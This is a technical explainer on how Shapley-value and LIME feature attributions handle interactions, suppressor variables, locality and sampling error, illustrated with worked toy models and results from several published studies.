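The sickness model has the terms 5 for fever, 5 for cough and −8 for the pair. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use a formula from 1963 that gives the Shapley value directly from these terms:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}$$

The Shapley value thus divides every interaction equally among the features involved. Fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1, and so does cough.

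LIME's regression divides interactions according to its weights. Suppose that it uses every coalition without a penalty, and that the proximity kernel multiplies the weight by a factor r for each feature removed. Each feature in a group T then receives p^(|T|−1) times α_T, where p = 1/(1 + r). For fever, this gives 5 − 8p:

| Factor r for each symptom removed | p | LIME's attribution for fever |
|---|---|---|
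| 1 (equal weights) | 1/2 | +1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | −0.33 |
| 1/10 | 10/11 | −2.27 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | close to −3 |

The limit of −3 is what fever adds for a patient who already has a cough. The shares LIME assigns also need not add up to the whole interaction. With p = 2/3, each feature in a group of three gets 4/9 of the group's term, so the three shares add up to 4/3 of the term.

### Two models with the same attributions

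Compare the sickness model with an additive one that gives one point for each symptom:

| Symptoms | Sickness model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| fever | 5 | 1 |
| cough | 5 | 1 |
| fever and cough | 2 | 2 |
| *Shapley value of each symptom* | *1* | *1* |

For a patient with both symptoms and a background row with neither, KernelExplainer returns the same explanation for the sickness model and the additive model, even though removing the cough raises the score by 3 in the sickness model and lowers it by 1 in the additive one. The additive model is the surrogate that KernelExplainer fits to the sickness model, so readers cannot tell from the attributions whether the surrogate is accurate.

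Fumagalli and colleagues prove a general result that explains the tie. They split every value function into an odd and an even part by comparing each coalition S with its complement, the coalition S̄ of all the features that S leaves out:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}$$

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The two models differ by 4 for fever alone, by 4 for cough alone and by 0 in the other two rows. Fever alone and cough alone are complements, so this difference is entirely even and does not affect the attributions. Even if both 5s were 500, the attributions would still be 1 and 1.

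With ten features, an explanation reduces 1,024 coalition values to ten attributions and an intercept. This unavoidably loses some information, because many different value functions produce the same explanation.

LIME gives more warning in this example because it reports the surrogate's R². With r = 1/2, R² is about 0.02 for the sickness model and 1 for the additive model. A user who checked it would see that LIME's attributions explain almost none of the variation in the sickness score.

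### Attributions as advice on what to change

An attribution of +1 for cough seems to suggest treating the cough, which would be bad advice under the sickness model.

This patient cares about the comparison in which only the cough changes, which is one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. With M features, its weight in the average is 1/M, or a tenth with ten features. In every other contribution, at least one other feature is missing too.

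*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) notes that choosing a desirable outcome as the background doesn't solve the problem, because the attributions still average over many comparisons and don't correspond to specific actions.

They also gave an example with a single feature, where interactions are impossible. A model returns 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets a score of 2, so x has an attribution of +2. She might conclude that a higher x would raise her score further, but 2 is the highest score the model can give. The attribution compares her value with the background and doesn't show how her score would change if x increased.

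Running the model on the changed input is a better way to advise someone on what to change. Kumar and colleagues point to methods built for this purpose, which search for a change that would produce the desired outcome. Some search only among characteristics that a person can change.

Replacing one feature at a time with background values and recording how much the output falls can also reveal interactions. If the features do not interact, the fall equals the replaced feature's Shapley value. In the sickness model, the output rises by 3, whereas an attribution of 1 would mean a fall of 1 if the features did not interact. This test needs only one coalition per feature.

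### Products of features

Kumar and colleagues traced the trouble with interactions to additivity, one of the assumptions used to derive the Shapley value. Additivity requires that if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two games. They cite a 1994 game theory textbook that calls this assumption mathematically convenient but less innocent than the others.

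Without additivity, other rules are possible. Kumar and colleagues constructed one that gives nothing to features that never contribute and divides the total equally among the rest. This rule is useless for a linear model, because a feature with a tiny effect gets as much as one with a huge effect. They argued that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some non-additive models.

Their example is a model that multiplies its d features, which are independent and have a mean of 0. The expected product is 0 if any feature is missing, so only the full set of features can have a nonzero value, and each feature has a Shapley value of f(x)/d. If the features are 10, 0.5 and 0.4, the output is 2 and each feature has a Shapley value of 2/3. Yet adding 1 to the third feature would raise the output by 5, while adding 1 to the first would raise it by only 0.2.

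The equal division is reasonable if the user instead asks why the output is 2 and not the average of 0, because all three features were equally necessary. The example is also extreme, because with means of 0 the model consists only of interaction.

Suppose instead that a model multiplies a flat's area by a rate per square metre. The two features are independent, with averages of 60 square metres and 3,000 euros. For a flat of 100 square metres at 3,300 euros, the Shapley values are +126,000 euros for area and +24,000 for the rate. The interaction accounts for only 12,000 euros of this total, so dividing it equally does little harm. An additive explanation is therefore more misleading when the interactions are large compared with the separate effects.

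### A model that switches between formulas

Many models apply different rules to different inputs. A decision tree does this at every split. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a simple case with six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0\end{cases}$$

When x₆ is negative, the model adds x₁ and x₂, and no change to x₃ or x₄ can affect the output. x₃ and x₄ still receive Shapley values because x₆ is missing from some coalitions. Its replacement values are positive half the time, and when they are, the model uses the other formula.

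If x₆ is already present, adding x₃ changes nothing. If x₆ is missing, adding x₃ changes the average output by x₃/2. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the exact attribution of x₃ is x₃/4. The exact attribution of x₁ is the average of x₁ and x₁/2, or 3x₁/4.

LIME separates the two formulas even less. With equal weights, x₆ is negative in half of its samples, so LIME gives the features of both formulas the same factor of 1/2. The proximity kernel helps only so far as it favours samples in which x₆ is negative. For one row, whose output is 0.5, the attributions are:

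| Feature | Value | Role for this row | Shapley value | LIME, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | added | 0.075 | 0.17 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | added | 0.300 | 0.17 |
| x₃ | 0.9 | none | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| x₄ | −0.6 | none | −0.150 | −0.50 |
| x₅ | any | none, for any row | 0 | 0 |
| x₆ | −0.3 | selects the formula | 0.050 | 0 |

The Shapley values rank x₃ above x₁, and LIME ranks both inactive features first. (LIME's numbers compare the quartile that contains the value with the other three quartiles.)

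Amoukou and Brunel tested this on three models of this kind and averaged over 50 runs. For each row, they took the k features the model used, excluding those that select the formula, and counted how many were among the k features with the largest attributions. Their remedy, R-LOCO, measures how much each row's prediction error grows when each feature is left out. It then groups rows with similar results and explains each row by its group's average.

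| Method | Sums | Sums with squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Leaving features out, averaged over all rows | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |

The 41% for Shapley values is hard to explain. Given the factors of 3/4 and 1/4, exact Shapley values should find about 80% of the active features in this model. Amoukou and Brunel used the exact explainer in the shap library, so a shortage of coalitions cannot be the reason. Something else in the experiment probably lowered the score. LIME's 53% is about as expected, because LIME hardly distinguishes the two formulas.

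The basic problem does not depend on these percentages. Amoukou and Brunel prove that Shapley values can credit inactive features in any model that divides the input space into boxes and uses a linear formula in each. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that, in large samples, LIME's attributions for a linear model are proportional to the model's coefficients and ignore unused features. For models that partition the input space, the paper finds artefacts that can mislead.

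Whether crediting x₃ is an error depends on the question, as with the product. If x₆ is unknown, learning that x₃ is 0.9 raises the expected output. Amoukou and Brunel call x₃ irrelevant even globally, meaning only that it does not help to select the formula, since the model uses x₃ for half of all rows. The model never uses x₅, which correctly gets zero. But both methods give a wrong answer about x₃ to a user who wants to know what mattered for this row.

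R-LOCO is also limited because it explains a group of rows and measures the size of a feature's influence but not its direction. Its basic version fails on a model from Amoukou and Brunel whose output is x₂ if x₁ is positive and −x₂ if x₁ is negative. Leaving out either feature produces the same error under both formulas, so the method cannot distinguish the formulas. Adding the signed errors solves this case.

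### Credit for suppressor variables

An additive explanation can mislead even when the model is additive. A suppressor variable is a feature that improves a model's predictions but carries no information about the target on its own. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region. The measurement contains noise, so the model also uses a sensor over an unaffected region to cancel it.

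In the simplest version, s is the signal to predict and d is independent noise. The features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Suppose s and d have mean 0, and one patient has s = 1 and d = 3. The features are then 4 and 3, and the model returns 1. With marginal replacement values, the Shapley values are +4 and −3. A doctor might take the −3 as evidence from the second region against epilepsy, but x₂ is independent of the target.

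Conditional values reduce this attribution without removing it. If s and d are normally distributed with equal variance, the Shapley values become +1.5 and −0.5. The second feature gives no information about s by itself, but it changes the best guess of s once x₁ is known.

Gjølbye and colleagues also built an example with an interaction. The target is the sign of the product s₁s₂, and the three features are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d. The third feature is again a suppressor. In 2,500 simulated rows, LIME and Kernel SHAP both gave it substantial attributions.

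Their remedy, PatternLocal, starts from the surrogate's coefficients and applies the surrogate to real training rows near the explained instance. It then measures how each feature varies together with the surrogate's output:

$$a_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, \tilde y)}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

Here ỹ is the surrogate's output. In the linear example ỹ equals s, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Gjølbye and colleagues also derive a zero for the example with an interaction, but their calculation uses covariances from the whole population. In a very small neighbourhood, continuous features vary almost independently, and the correction disappears. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to capture the correlation that the noise creates between features.

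The larger tests used images whose important pixels were known in advance. One benchmark had 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which simple shapes determined the class. In half the scenarios, smooth background noise turned some pixels outside the shapes into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat LIME and the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and smooth noise, it did no better than simple edge filters, which do not use the model.

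The other benchmark had 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the attributions would have to move across the image to match the lesions, so lower scores are better. PatternLocal scored 0.166 and LIME 0.171, while the best method, which uses the network's gradients, scored 0.101. They suspect that counting every patch, including those with low attributions, put PatternLocal and LIME at a disadvantage. These benchmarks include LIME but not Kernel SHAP, so the direct evidence about Kernel SHAP comes from the small example.

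The attribution of −3 correctly describes the model, which subtracts x₂ and would predict worse without it. An engineer deciding which sensors to keep needs to know this. But it is an error to treat an attribution as evidence that the feature is related to the disease.

### Reporting the interactions

The direct remedy for interactions is to show them. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of two features over all coalitions S of the other features:

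$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

With two features, the only coalition of other features is the empty one, so the index equals the simple interaction defined earlier. A common way to report it is to subtract half of each interaction from the Shapley values of the two features, which leaves their main effects. For the sickness model, the main effects are 5 and 5 and the interaction is −8. For the additive model, they are 1, 1 and 0. The two explanations now differ, and each reproduces all four of its model's scores.

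Interaction values also solve the switching example. There, x₃, which has a value of 0.9, has a main effect of +0.45 and an interaction with x₆ of −0.45. These cancel, which shows that x₃ adds nothing once x₆ is known. For x₁, the main effect and the interaction are both +0.05, and they add up to its full contribution of 0.1. Interaction values don't help with suppressor variables in a linear model, because such a model has no interactions.

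Pairwise interactions are not always enough to describe a model exactly. Suppose a model returns 12 if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and none of them holds in the background row. Each condition has a Shapley value of 4, and each of the three pairs has an interaction of 6, split equally between its two conditions. Each condition's main effect is then 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, although no condition has any effect alone. An exact description would need a term for all three conditions together.

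The number of terms also grows quickly. With 30 features there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, too many to read through. A user may do better to pick the two or three features that matter for a decision and look at the model's outputs for every combination of them.

Another remedy is to add interaction terms to the surrogate, which LIME's general formula allows. With a term for the pair, a regression on the sickness model returns 5 for each feature and −8 for the pair. But if a model has interactions among larger groups of features that the surrogate leaves out, the regression again spreads them over the terms it has, according to its weights.

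Some newer estimators fit interaction terms but do not report them. They use polynomial surrogates only to calculate ordinary Shapley values from fewer model runs. After fitting 5, 5 and −8, such an estimator divides the −8 between the symptoms and returns 1 for each. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP fits only the odd part of the value function, because the even part cannot affect the Shapley values. It therefore leaves out everything that distinguishes the sickness model from the additive one.

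## How local the explanations are

An additive surrogate cannot reproduce a complicated model everywhere, but it may come close enough in a small area around the explained instance. This idea is why the L in LIME stands for "local", and people also call KernelExplainer's output a local explanation. "Local" can mean three things here.

An explanation can be local in three senses. It can concern a single prediction, as every explanation from LIME or KernelExplainer does. It can be local in feature values, resting mainly on inputs with values close to those of the explained instance, such as flats of 75 to 85 square metres when the explained flat has 80. Or it can be local in coalitions, resting mainly on samples that keep most of the instance's features unchanged. A sample that keeps the flat's floor and distance but has 800 square metres is close in coalitions, because only one feature has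 changed, but far away in feature values.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes "local" as a loose term for closeness under some distance measure that the application or the user determines. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared six methods in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*. They found that all six aim to reproduce the model's behaviour near the explained instance, but that there is no consensus on what "near" means.

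### The width of LIME's kernel

LIME's proximity kernel, exp(−D²/σ²), depends on the distance D and the kernel width σ. In the table version with bins, D compares two lists of ones and zeros. If k features have changed, the Euclidean distance is √k. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*, give LIME's default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, M. The weight is then

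$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{k}{0.5625\,M}\right)$$

With this default, the weight depends only on the share of features that have changed. A sample with every feature changed has a weight of 0.17, and one with three quarters changed, the average under quartile bins, has a weight of 0.26. The R package lime takes the square root of the kernel, which raises these weights to 0.41 and 0.51. In DIANNA, another library that builds on LIME, *Source code for lime_tabular* sets the width to 25 regardless of the number of columns. With ten features, a sample that shares nothing with the explained instance then has a weight of 0.98, so the kernel has almost no effect.

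Binning also removes information about how far a value has moved. In an example from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, the explained instance is (1, 1, 1), and LIME gives the sample (1, 1, 10000) more weight than (1, 2, 2) because the first changes only one feature. LIME's tabular version is therefore somewhat local in coalitions but not in feature values.

Narrowing the kernel makes LIME's explanations more local, but soon leaves too few samples with much weight. With ten features in quartile bins, only about one sample in 34,000 differs from the explained instance in at most one feature. Without bins, LIME can measure distance in feature values, but the user still has to choose a kernel width, and the best width depends on how quickly the model's output changes around the instance.

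Laugel and colleagues demonstrated this with a random forest trained on part of a dataset of 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents. For three points in different places, LIME produced boundaries with similar slopes that followed the overall direction of the forest's boundary, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each point.

They then measured how well the surrogate agreed with the model on new points drawn from a small ball around each explained instance. They compared LIME's default width, a narrower width that they chose separately for each dataset, and a method of their own that samples at the decision boundary. A score of 1 means perfect agreement:

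| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Samples at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Narrowing the kernel nearly solved the problem for the crescents, which have only two features. It made little difference on the other datasets, and on the tennis data the score fell, though by far less than the scores vary between instances. Lecture slides for the university course Interpretable Machine Learning also conclude from this work that when samples come from the whole input space, features with a wide influence can hide those that matter only locally, even if the kernel is narrow.

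The method that did best first searches outward from the explained instance until it finds an input that the model puts in another class. It then draws samples evenly from a ball around that input. This guarantees samples from both classes, but it explains the nearest part of the boundary, which may be some distance from the explained instance. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that the user still has to choose the size of the ball, and that one point may not be enough to describe a boundary that lies in several directions.

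The choice of width can also change the sign of a feature's coefficient. Amoukou and Brunel used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions on the German Credit data with two widths, the median distance between rows and half that distance. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. Both widths are reasonable, and a user couldn't tell from the output which to prefer.

The distance measure is also a choice. For tables that mix numbers and categories, the textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* describes a measure with a setting for how much categories count relative to numbers, and warns that distances for mixed data can be hard to determine properly. The Gower distance needs no kernel width, but according to the lecture slides it still gives distant points some weight, which makes the explanations rather global.

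### When the nearest samples are impossible

A narrower kernel can make an explanation worse even when samples are plentiful. In the example of the two features that are always equal, the explained instance is (1,1) and the model's output for the impossible row (1,0) is 1 + c. Suppose that each changed feature multiplies a sample's weight by w. The four rows then have these weights:

| Row | Occurs in real data | Output | Weight |
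|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | no | 1 + c | w |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | w |
| (0,0) | yes | 0 | w² |

Because the weights multiply, each LIME coefficient is the weighted average output when the feature keeps its value, minus the weighted average when it does not:

$$\begin{aligned}
\beta_1 &= \frac{1+w(1+c)}{1+w}-0 = 1+\frac{cw}{1+w}\\
\beta_2 &= \frac{1}{1+w}-\frac{1+c}{1+w} = -\frac{c}{1+w}
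\end{aligned}$$

For c = 4, the attributions change as follows:

| w | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2.33 | −2.67 | −0.33 |
| 1/10 | 1.36 | −3.64 | −2.27 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | close to −4 | close to −3 |

As w shrinks, the attributions approach 1 and −c. The first feature's attribution stops depending on the impossible row, but the second feature's becomes twice as dependent on it as with equal weights. Equal weights at least make the attributions sum to 1, the real difference between the outputs for (1,1) and (0,0), but with a narrow kernel the sum approaches 1 − c.

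The cause is how LIME measures distance. When features are correlated, real rows differ in several of them at once. The samples with only one changed feature are the nearest to the original row, but also the most likely to be impossible. Small changes to continuous features are less likely to produce impossible samples, since a flat of 81 square metres can have the same number of rooms as one of 80.

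### The Shapley kernel for four features

KernelExplainer has no width to adjust. With four features, the Shapley kernel gives a coalition of one a weight of 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25. Here are all its weights next to LIME's at the default width:

| Original values kept | Number of coalitions | Shapley kernel | LIME's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
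| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 0.17 |

With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a row that keeps one original value the same weight as a row that keeps three. The row that keeps none has the least influence in LIME, but in Kernel SHAP the surrogate must match its value exactly. These weights follow from the properties that define the Shapley value, which do not include closeness to the explained instance. Kernel SHAP is therefore not local in coalitions. It is not local in feature values either, because every background row counts equally within a coalition, however much it differs from that instance. Its explanations are local only in the sense that each one explains a single prediction.

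### A boundary that the attributions do not show

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use a small model to show what this means for a user. The model has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its output is 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, so the output jumps at x₁ = 0.

Take an instance with x₂ = 2. The average of x₂² over the population is 1, and x₁ is positive half the time. The coalition values are then:

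| Features kept | Value if x₁ is positive | Value if x₁ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 2 | −1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 2 |
| both | 8 | −4 |

For a positive x₁, its Shapley value is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,(2-0.5)+\tfrac12\,(8-2)=3.75$$

For a negative x₁, the attribution is −3.75. The calculation uses only the sign of x₁, so the attribution is 3.75 whether x₁ is 0.01 or 3. Yet at 0.01, a decrease of 0.01 lowers the output from 8 to −4, while at 3, a decrease of 2.9 does not change it. The attribution therefore does not show how small a change in x₁ would alter the prediction. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues found that LIME's attributions for x₁ were also constant on each side of the boundary.

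### Neighbourhood SHAP

Their remedy, Neighbourhood SHAP, keeps the Shapley kernel and changes the value function. It gives each background row a weight according to how close its replacement values are to the explained instance's own:

$$v_{\text{nbrd}}(S)=\frac{\sum_{k} d_k\, f\bigl(x_S,\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_{k} d_k},\qquad d_k=\exp\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S},\,b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

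Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to background data close to the instance being explained, measuring distance on the features it replaces. When it replaces a flat's area, for example, background flats of about the same area get more weight, so the explanation describes how the flat differs from similar flats instead of from all flats. Aas and colleagues used similar weights to estimate conditional values, but they measured distance on the features kept.

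For the model with the jump, the new attributions can be calculated exactly. With x₂ = 2, a width of 0.5 and an unlimited supply of background rows, they are:

| x₁ | Kernel SHAP: x₁ | Neighbourhood SHAP: x₁ | Neighbourhood SHAP: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.75 | 5.34 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 0.04 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 1.46 |

Now x₁ matters a great deal near the boundary but does not matter far from it. The attribution of x₂ is smaller than its ordinary Shapley value of 3.75 because the neighbours also have large values of x₂.

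A second example separates all three methods. A model returns x₃ if x₁ or x₂ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is spread evenly between −2 and 2, and the explained instance has 1.001 for all three. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report these attributions:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.624 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, width 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.079 |

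Changing x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect, because the other is still above 1. LIME gives more weight to samples with few changes, so it assigns almost no importance to either feature. But decreasing both by 0.002 would bring the output down to 0. Neighbourhood SHAP accounts for such small joint changes and assigns all three features about equal importance.

The limited results on real data point the same way. In data on bicycle rentals, one day had a normalised temperature of 0.82, compared with a median of 0.50. Its temperature had a positive ordinary Shapley value but a negative one in a narrow neighbourhood. Rentals generally rise with temperature (correlation +0.47), but among days within 0.05 of this temperature the correlation was −0.08. For a house in Boston, the attribution of the area's lower-status population likewise changed from negative to positive. Its correlation with price was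 −0.76 overall and +0.15 among houses within one percentage point of this one. These are single cases, the local correlations are weak, and a correlation in the data is only indirect evidence about the model. Still, they show why no single neighbourhood width can be right, because the warmth of a hot day raises rentals compared with an average day, while a little more warmth may lower them.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also used the surrogates to predict the output of a boosted-tree model on altered rows. Near the explained instance, surrogates with a small width predicted significantly better than those with a large width. The advantage was smaller with more features, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring distance in many dimensions. In another test, a model predicted reoffending from race on realistic rows and from an unrelated column on all others. For ten randomly chosen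 defendants, the unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, which gave race a larger share than Kernel SHAP did.

However, Neighbourhood SHAP requires the user to choose a width and a distance, which the Shapley kernel had made unnecessary. All attributions also shrink towards zero as the width does, because an instance hardly differs from its closest neighbours. Users can therefore compare attributions across widths only after rescaling them. In sparse regions, a few background rows determine the result. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing a width at which the closest quarter of the rows has no more than three quarters of the total weight, and plotting the attributions over a range of widths. Trying another width requires no further runs of the model, because only the weights change.

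Neighbourhood SHAP does not fix the problem in the example of the two equal features. With c = 4 and w = 0.1, its attributions are about +0.23 and −0.22, although the difference to explain is only 0.01. Nearly all of each attribution comes from impossible rows. The method produces realistic samples only if the data are "to some extent coherent", as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues put it, and two isolated points do not meet that condition.

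A related method, Smoothed SHAP, still compares each instance with the whole population, but averages the attributions of similar instances. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues applied it to a 42-year-old in the census data for whom the model predicted a 9% probability of a high income. Age had a positive Shapley value for this person and education a negative one, but the averages for similar people had the opposite signs. Such a result suggests that a small error in the recorded data could change the explanation. Averaging does not describe the model's output near the instance more accurately, because it can hide real changes.

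### Neighbourhoods learned from data

The methods so far define a neighbourhood by a distance that someone chooses in advance. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe three that adapt it to the data or the model:

- LEAP estimates how many dimensions the data really have around the explained instance. It then draws samples within that smaller space, which should keep them closer to realistic combinations.
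- PALEX replaces random groups of features with values from the data, much as KernelExplainer does, but weights each sample by how often it shares frequent patterns with the explained instance.
- LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects candidates, to find similar inputs both in the explained instance's class and outside it.

Poyiadzi and colleagues applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and the boundary method of Laugel and colleagues to the same neural network prediction. The methods' samples covered very different areas. This shows that the methods examine different parts of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show which method explains it best. Poyiadzi and colleagues conclude that researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem, and that a rejected customer and a regulator looking for discrimination probably need different neighbourhoods.

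Regional explanations replace the neighbourhood of one instance with a group of instances that the model treats alike. R-LOCO, the remedy for models that switch between formulas, works this way. Amoukou and Brunel also tried grouping rows by their feature values instead of by the effects of leaving features out. The share of active features that the method found then fell from 97% to 89% for the model with sums, from 86% to 74% for the one with squares and roots, and from 67% to 65% for the one with products. So the model does not always handle rows with similar values in the same way. When a group contains rows from different formulas, their explanations are mixed in proportion to the number of misplaced rows.

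On real data, Amoukou and Brunel set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's errors grew. R-LOCO's ranking did best on a diabetes dataset. On California house prices, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that. This test is less conclusive than the one with known formulas, because zero is itself a meaningful value. For the house prices, R-LOCO needed 33.5 seconds of preparation and up to 2.7 gigabytes of memory, but then explained the test rows in 0.03 seconds. SHAP took 20.7 seconds in total and LIME took 34.7, each with less than 10 megabytes.

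Regions do not show how close an instance is to a boundary either. In the model with the jump, when x₂ = 2, leaving out x₁ changes the prediction by 6 whether x₁ is 0.01 or 3.

### Whether Shapley values should describe a neighbourhood

A defender of Kernel SHAP can reply that Shapley values were derived to divide the difference between one output and the average output among the features. This comparison involves the whole population, not a neighbourhood. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar distinction, associating LIME with the question of which neighbourhood counts as local and SHAP with the question of what a feature's absence means.

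On this view, 3.75 is the right answer for x₁. Suppose two people live on the cheaper side of a tax border, one 100 metres from it and the other 50 kilometres away. Living on that side lowers both their bills to the same extent. Similarly, the output of 8 exceeds the average of 0.5 partly because x₁ is positive, and how far it is above zero makes no difference.

The reply is a sound defence of the definition, but not of LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed to be faithful to the model near the explained instance. It also gives no reason to prefer comparing an instance with the whole population. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that the Shapley axioms hold for any value function, including theirs, so a user can compare a flat with similar flats without giving up any of the axioms.

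A surrogate fitted in a small area is not a safe alternative either. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted a linear model around individual instances to explain the model with the jump. For x₁ between −0.4 and 0, it gave x₂ a positive attribution, although raising x₂ from 2 lowers the output there. The neighbourhood extended across the boundary, and the larger effect on the other side dominated the fit. To find how far x₁ can fall before the prediction changes, it is simpler to lower x₁ in small steps, run the model each time and see where the output jumps.

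## Sampling error and default settings

The hand calculations so far used either every coalition or an unlimited number of samples, but real explanations often use neither. KernelExplainer samples coalitions when there are many features, and LIME always samples at random. Rerunning either with a different random seed therefore gives somewhat different attributions.

More samples reduce this error, but they don't fix problems caused by the other assumptions. In the example of the two features that are always equal, KernelExplainer uses all four coalitions, so every run gives the same attributions. With c = 4, these are 3/2 and −1, even though they depend on a row that never occurs. The choice of background rows adds a separate error, which shrinks with more rows but not with more coalitions.

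### How much the default budget covers

Unless the user sets another number, KernelExplainer evaluates 2M + 2,048 coalitions for M features, according to the SHAP documentation. The surrogate must match the empty and the full coalition exactly, which leaves 2^M − 2 others:

| Features | Partial coalitions | Default budget | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,068 | all |
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | all |
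| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% |
| 14 | 16,382 | 2,076 | 13% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,822 | 2,108 | 0.0002% |

With up to 11 features, the program evaluates each partial coalition once, so there is no sampling error. With more features, according to its source code, it starts with the coalitions that keep or replace only one feature, because they have the largest weights. It then moves on to other sizes as long as the budget allows, and draws the remaining coalitions at random. With 30 features, it evaluates the 60 coalitions that keep or replace only one feature and draws the other 2,048 at random.

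As in an opinion poll, the error depends mainly on the number of draws and how much the answers vary, and hardly at all on the size of the population. Sampling a tiny share of the population therefore does not by itself mean a large error.

### Bias, variance and convergence

The expected squared error of an estimated attribution has two parts:

$$E\bigl[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\bigr]=\bigl(E[\hat\phi_i]-\phi_i\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)$$

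The first part is the squared bias, where the bias is the difference between the average estimate over many runs and the true Shapley value. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the estimates from single runs scatter around their average.

The fever and cough example is small enough to work out both. Suppose an explainer draws n partial coalitions at random, with replacement, and a share p of them is "fever alone" while the rest are "cough alone". The two attributions must add up to 2, so the regression minimises

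$$p\,(5-a)^2+(1-p)\,(3+a)^2,$$

where a is fever's attribution. The minimum is at a = 8p − 3. If p is exactly 1/2, fever gets the correct value of 1. If every draw happens to be "fever alone", fever gets 5 and cough −3.

The share p has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so Fever's attribution has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4/√n. The attribution is unbiased, but halving its standard deviation takes four times as many draws. The standard deviation is 1 with 16 draws, 0.5 with 64 and 0.1 with 1,600.

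The 4 in this formula is the surrogate's error on the single-symptom rows. The surrogate makes no error on the additive model that gives one point per symptom, so fever gets exactly 1 regardless of the draws. The interactions that an additive explanation hides therefore also make its estimates noisy.

With more features, the estimator can have some bias. Covert and Lee compared the original estimator with a version whose bias is provably zero. They explained 100 rows from each of several datasets and repeated each explanation 100 times with 256 coalitions. Both versions had a bias close to zero, often much smaller than their variance. For a single census prediction that they examined more closely, the unbiased version had a much higher variance than the original, so its estimates were worse.

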